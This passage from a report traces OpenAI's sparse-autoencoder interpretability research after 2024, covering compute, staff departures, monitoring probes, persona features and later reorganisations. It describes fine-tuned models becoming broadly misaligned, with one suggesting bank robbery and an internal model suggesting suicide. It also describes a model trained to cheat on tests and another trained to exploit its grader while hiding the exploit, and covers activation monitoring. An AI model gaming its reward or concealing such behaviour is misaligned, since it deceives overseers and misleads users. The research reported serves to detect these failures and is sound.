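The main run was also small relative to OpenAI's spending on compute. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, it cost around $200,000, including the use of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, 1% of which is $50 million. The team did not exist for most of 2024, but even a few months at 1% would have paid for the run many times over.

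A team can have enough computing over a year and still have too few chips at any one time. The main run needed at least 512 chips at once, so a team with a steady 250 to 500 would have had to stop all its other work and still request more. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI routinely refused such requests. The paper shows that the researchers got enough chips at least once, but not how long they waited or what they gave up.

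A small share of the compute would have constrained the team much more clearly at the next big increase in SAE size. Gao and colleagues thought that more latents and more training tokens might make the features easier to interpret. By their measurements, an SAE with a billion latents, about 60 times as many, would need about 15 times as many tokens and so about 900 times as much computing to train, or 60–120% of the compute used to train GPT-4. They expected the rule for tokens to break down eventually, and they hoped that running only part of the SAE on each token would reduce the computing needed for larger dictionaries. Without that reduction, training one SAE of that size would have taken the team roughly a year at 20% of the assumed compute, three to six years at 5%, and at least fifteen years at 1%.

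## What happened to the research and its staff

OpenAI continued its SAE research for at least 18 months after June 2024 and tested the method on GPT-4o, a newer model, much as it had said it would. But the SAEs in its later papers were all much smaller than the one for GPT-4, and its published SAE work seems to stop in December 2025. OpenAI had also lost nearly half of its long-term safety researchers by late August 2024, and by May 2026 the researcher who had worked on all of the later papers had joined Anthropic.

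### Who left and who stayed

About 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety, and about 16 of them remained in late August 2024, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee. Goldman (2024) reported his count in *Exodus at OpenAI* and named eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike. They included Jeffrey Wu, who had managed the core researchers on the SAE paper. Collin Burns, first author on the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong generalization paper, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, first author on its prover-verifier games paper, had also left.

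Kokotajlo's numbers are rough. He left in April, so he must have relied on other people for news of later departures, and his group of 30 was wider than the Superalignment team. Still, an OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record but did not dispute the count. The list of names also makes a heavy loss credible.

Their reasons for leaving are less clear. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products, though he could not speak for all of them. John Schulman, the co-founder who may have briefly taken over the team's work, gave a different account when he left for Anthropic that August. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research" and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Schulman said this under his own name and knew those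 leaders well, but people are usually polite in farewell messages. If he did take over from Leike, he was also partly describing support for his own work.

OpenAI's interpretability researchers lost two managers in about six months. William Saunders, who had managed the four people whose work led to *Transformer Debugger*, resigned on 15 February 2024. Wu had left by late August, within twelve weeks of the SAE paper's release.

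The paper's other main contributors stayed longer. Most of the dates below come from later papers, so they show when someone was still at OpenAI, not when they left:

| Author of the SAE paper | Later record |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao | At OpenAI in November 2025 |
| Tom Dupré la Tour | At OpenAI in December 2025 |
| Henk Tillman | At OpenAI in April 2025 |
| Jeffrey Wu | Left OpenAI by August 2024; at Anthropic by May 2026 |
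| Gabriel Goh | Thanked in an OpenAI paper in November 2025; employer not given |
| Rajan Troll | Thanked in the same paper; employer not given |
| Alec Radford | Left OpenAI in December 2024 to do independent research |
| Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic in May 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 |

Three of the four people who did most of the work on the SAE paper were therefore still at OpenAI at least ten months after its release. Even Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining safety researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. This supports OpenAI's May 2024 claim that it would continue the team's work elsewhere in the company.

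Some of the team's other research moved to a competitor. Leike went to Anthropic, where he would work on subjects including automated alignment research, weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*. All three had been central to the Superalignment plan.

### Using SAEs to monitor GPT-4o

OpenAI had proposed two uses for its features, monitoring and steering. Its researchers published a test of monitoring in April 2025 and a test of steering that June. Both tests used GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT at the time.

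In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared several ways of checking text for harassment, violence, false answers or a negative opinion of a film. One dataset had 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. Dan Mossing did not work on the 2024 SAE paper but was the first author of *Transformer Debugger*.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, is a common way to monitor activations. It multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and uses the sum to classify a passage, for example by whether it contains violence. An SAE probe does the same with latents. Tillman and Mossing recorded each latent's strongest activity in each passage, kept the roughly 1,000 latents that differed most between the two kinds of passage, and trained the classifier on those.

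The SAE probes beat ordinary probes, but the researchers got even better results by first asking GPT-4o a question about the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and then applying an ordinary probe to the model's activations. They recommended this method for companies with enough compute to run the model again on each passage. For monitoring with less compute, they recommended SAE probes, which can use activations the model has already produced while writing its answer.

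In this experiment, one of the 2024 paper's authors directly tested what OpenAI had said it would try. The experiment used stored text, so it does not show that OpenAI ever used SAEs to monitor ChatGPT's conversations with the public.

The 2024 work was limited to 64 tokens of text at a time. Tillman and Mossing also addressed this weakness, training their SAE on stretches of up to 960 tokens.

### Finding and steering "personas"

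Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to investigate why a model trained further on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank.

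The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers from one field at a time, including health, law and personal finance. Copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, while copies trained on incorrect ones became broadly misaligned. To find out what had changed inside them, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents:

1. They recorded the latents' activity on 44 test questions before and after the extra training.
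2. They picked out the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most.
3. They steered GPT-4o with each of these, adding the latent's pattern to the activations as the model wrote its answers.
4. They kept the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment without making the answers incoherent, and read the passages that activated them.

The strongest of the ten latents was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it "toxic persona". Adding its pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. They suggest that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also picks up the rest of their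 behaviour.

The toxic persona latent might also serve as an early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared only when the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which had scored zero too.

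This result is much more practical than the 2024 experiment on swearing in GPT-2, and Wang and colleagues wrote that it had raised their opinion of SAEs. They also explained that the case was relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it reliably, and were comparing two versions of a model that differed by a short period of training. SAEs may not have been necessary. As the researchers note, another group found a pattern with similar effects simply by subtracting a model's average activations during good answers from those during bad ones.

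The finding seems to hold outside OpenAI. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that the same kinds of feature, including those for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, grew stronger in every misaligned model tested. Features for refusing requests and empathetic language grew weaker. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, so someone still had to sort through them.

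The persona paper is also evidence about what OpenAI allowed its researchers to publish. Kokotajlo had told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what was appropriate to publish. Yet Wang and colleagues reported unflattering results about OpenAI's own models. For example, an internal version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide in response to ordinary questions. Kokotajlo had worked on governance, though, and may have meant a different kind of research.

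### Finding the latents behind a bad answer

In December 2025, Dupré la Tour and Mossing tried to remove one of those limits in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Their method needs only one model, provided that the model sometimes answers the same question well and sometimes badly.

The aim is to find the latents that caused the bad answers. The researchers could set one latent's pattern back to its average level and see how much less likely the bad answer became, but they would need a separate run of the model for each of about two million latents. They used a cheaper approximation:

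δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

d is the latent's pattern, a is the model's current activations, and ā is their average over many texts. The dot means to multiply two lists of numbers item by item and add the results, so (a − ā) · d measures how much more of the pattern is present than usual. The loss is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability, and g is the rate at which the loss changes as the activations change.

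Suppose a pattern's level is 5 instead of its usual 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.1. Then δ = −(−0.1)(5 − 1) = 0.4, so returning the pattern to its usual level should raise the loss by about 0.4. The researchers need to calculate g only once per answer to work out δ for every latent. The estimate is poor when the effect of each extra unit changes a lot between the two levels.

Dupré la Tour and Mossing calculated δ for good and bad answers and looked for the latents where it differed most. They tested this on a model that gave broadly misaligned answers and one that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. In both cases, the top 100 latents included more that could steer the model than the 100 found by comparing activity. The same latent, which was most active on heated political argument, ranked first both times. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate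 agreement by 40%.

### How large the later SAEs were

OpenAI's later SAEs had smaller dictionaries, although Gao and colleagues had hoped for larger ones. Tillman and Mossing used about 512,000 latents, a thirty-second as many as in 2024. Wang and colleagues used an eighth as many as in 2024, and Dupré la Tour and Mossing described a dictionary of about that size as typical for their work.

Computing fell less sharply than the number of latents, at least for the SAE in the monitoring paper. Tillman and Mossing trained it on 136 billion tokens, compared with 40 billion for the GPT-4 SAE. If GPT-4o's activations are about as wide as GPT-4's, scoring the latents took roughly a tenth as many operations as in 2024. But the researchers went through their data eight times, so if the 136 billion counts each token only once, it took about 85% as many.

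OpenAI may have refused the researchers more chips, or the researchers may have found that two million latents were enough. The second explanation is plausible because they were now looking for a few useful latents, not trying to list every concept in the model. Either way, this research needed far less compute than an SAE with a billion latents would, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would have provided that much.

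### Gao's work on weight-sparse models

Leo Gao, who did the most work on the 2024 paper, moved on to a different method. SAEs find concepts in a model but do not show how the model computes them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make the computation readable by training new models in which almost every connection is missing.

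A weight is the strength of a connection in a neural network. In an ordinary model nearly all the weights are in use, so each neuron affects many others. The researchers trained small models on computer code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining parts formed the circuit for that task, which was on average about a sixteenth the size of the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

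One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The sparse model does this with a circuit of only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, a later part of the model locates the opening mark and copies its type.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. They found that a model tracked how deeply a list was nested inside other lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label on an SAE latent, because the prediction could have been wrong.

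Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues thought sparse models were unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They began connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one through "bridges", which work much like SAEs. They also proposed building sparse models as capable as GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so without improvements to the method, a sparse equivalent might take 1.5 to 15 times as much computing as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. A project of that size would test OpenAI's support for safety research much more than anything its interpretability researchers had published so far.

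Researchers outside OpenAI have taken up the idea. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a study funded by Pivotal Research, examined the individual weights of such models. It cites a 2026 LessWrong post whose title describes the circuits as potentially "interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning that an explanation can be easy to read and still misdescribe how the model works.

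Of the six authors in 2025, only Gao had also co-written the 2024 paper, though the six thanked four of his 2024 co-authors, Goh, Radford, Troll and Wu, for discussions and feedback. Fifteen people wrote the four OpenAI papers and posts from 2025, and three of them had co-written the 2024 paper. OpenAI had therefore put new people on the research, although some of the 15 probably worked mainly on other safety research.

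### Doubts about SAEs elsewhere

Gao's change of method does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had withdrawn its support, because researchers elsewhere were also losing confidence in SAEs. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did this better than SAEs and needed little compute. Rajamanoharan had earlier worked on improving SAEs, as first author of the paper on gated SAEs.

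*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. SAEs at first looked promising for tasks such as detecting poor-quality datasets, but simpler methods did about as well. Korznikov and colleagues cited a growing number of such disappointing results as the reason for their own tests in 2026.

Tillman and Mossing's better results for SAE probes do not necessarily contradict this. They noted that other researchers had found little benefit from SAEs in many settings unless those researchers took each latent's strongest activity across a whole passage, as Tillman and Mossing did. A probe also has an advantage when people already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it, while SAEs should be more useful when nobody knows what is wrong with a model.

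In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested that case with a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They asked an AI agent to discover this motive with different sets of tools. SAEs revealed individual quirks, such as a taste for putting chocolate in recipes, but did not reliably help the agent find the reason for them. The agent did better with the paper's new method, in which one language model describes activations in ordinary prose and another tries to rebuild them from the description. However, the SAE was at a disadvantage because the researchers had trained it only on general text. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model under investigation.

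These doubts could explain why OpenAI's SAEs stopped growing and why Gao tried something else. But OpenAI did not abandon the method in 2025. Its researchers were still recommending SAEs in June and published new SAE work in December. Work on SAEs also continued elsewhere. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 described them as a valuable tool and introduced a new version that averages activity over a whole turn of a conversation.

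### What changed in 2026

Dan Mossing co-wrote all four of OpenAI's interpretability publications from 2025. He led the company's mechanistic interpretability team that November, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted by mishka_discord (2025). By May 2026 he was at Anthropic, where he and Wu co-wrote the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

OpenAI seems to have published no SAE research after December 2025. In late November 2026, the front page of its alignment research blog featured a post on a way to find useful conversations for safety tests and an essay by Jakub Pachocki on keeping increasingly capable AI aligned. The team may have shrunk after Mossing left, moved to other methods, or continued with work that OpenAI has not published. There is too little evidence to tell which.

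OpenAI also reorganised its safety work several times that year. Early in 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team was set up in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone, so its end is weak evidence about support for technical research. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

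In July OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, according to a *Wired* report cited in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo to staff. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems and a co-author of the persona paper, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily replaced him. The new structure resembles the integration of safety and research that OpenAI described in May 2024, and the same arguments for and against it apply.

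In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in different areas are now responsible for the work, so they disagree mainly about whether those people still form a team.

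None of these changes is known to have affected the interpretability researchers directly. But within a few years OpenAI restructured the Superalignment team and at least one other safety group, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow what happens to any one line of research.

The publications of 2025 also do not show what share of OpenAI's chips the interpretability researchers received, or whether they asked for more. The company does use compute for safety in other ways. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, a model released in 2026, OpenAI says it uses tools to monitor all external use of the model for signs of misalignment, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. OpenAI could count this monitoring towards its 20% under Altman's 2024 version of the pledge, but it is much less clear that monitoring a product already in use would qualify under the original version.
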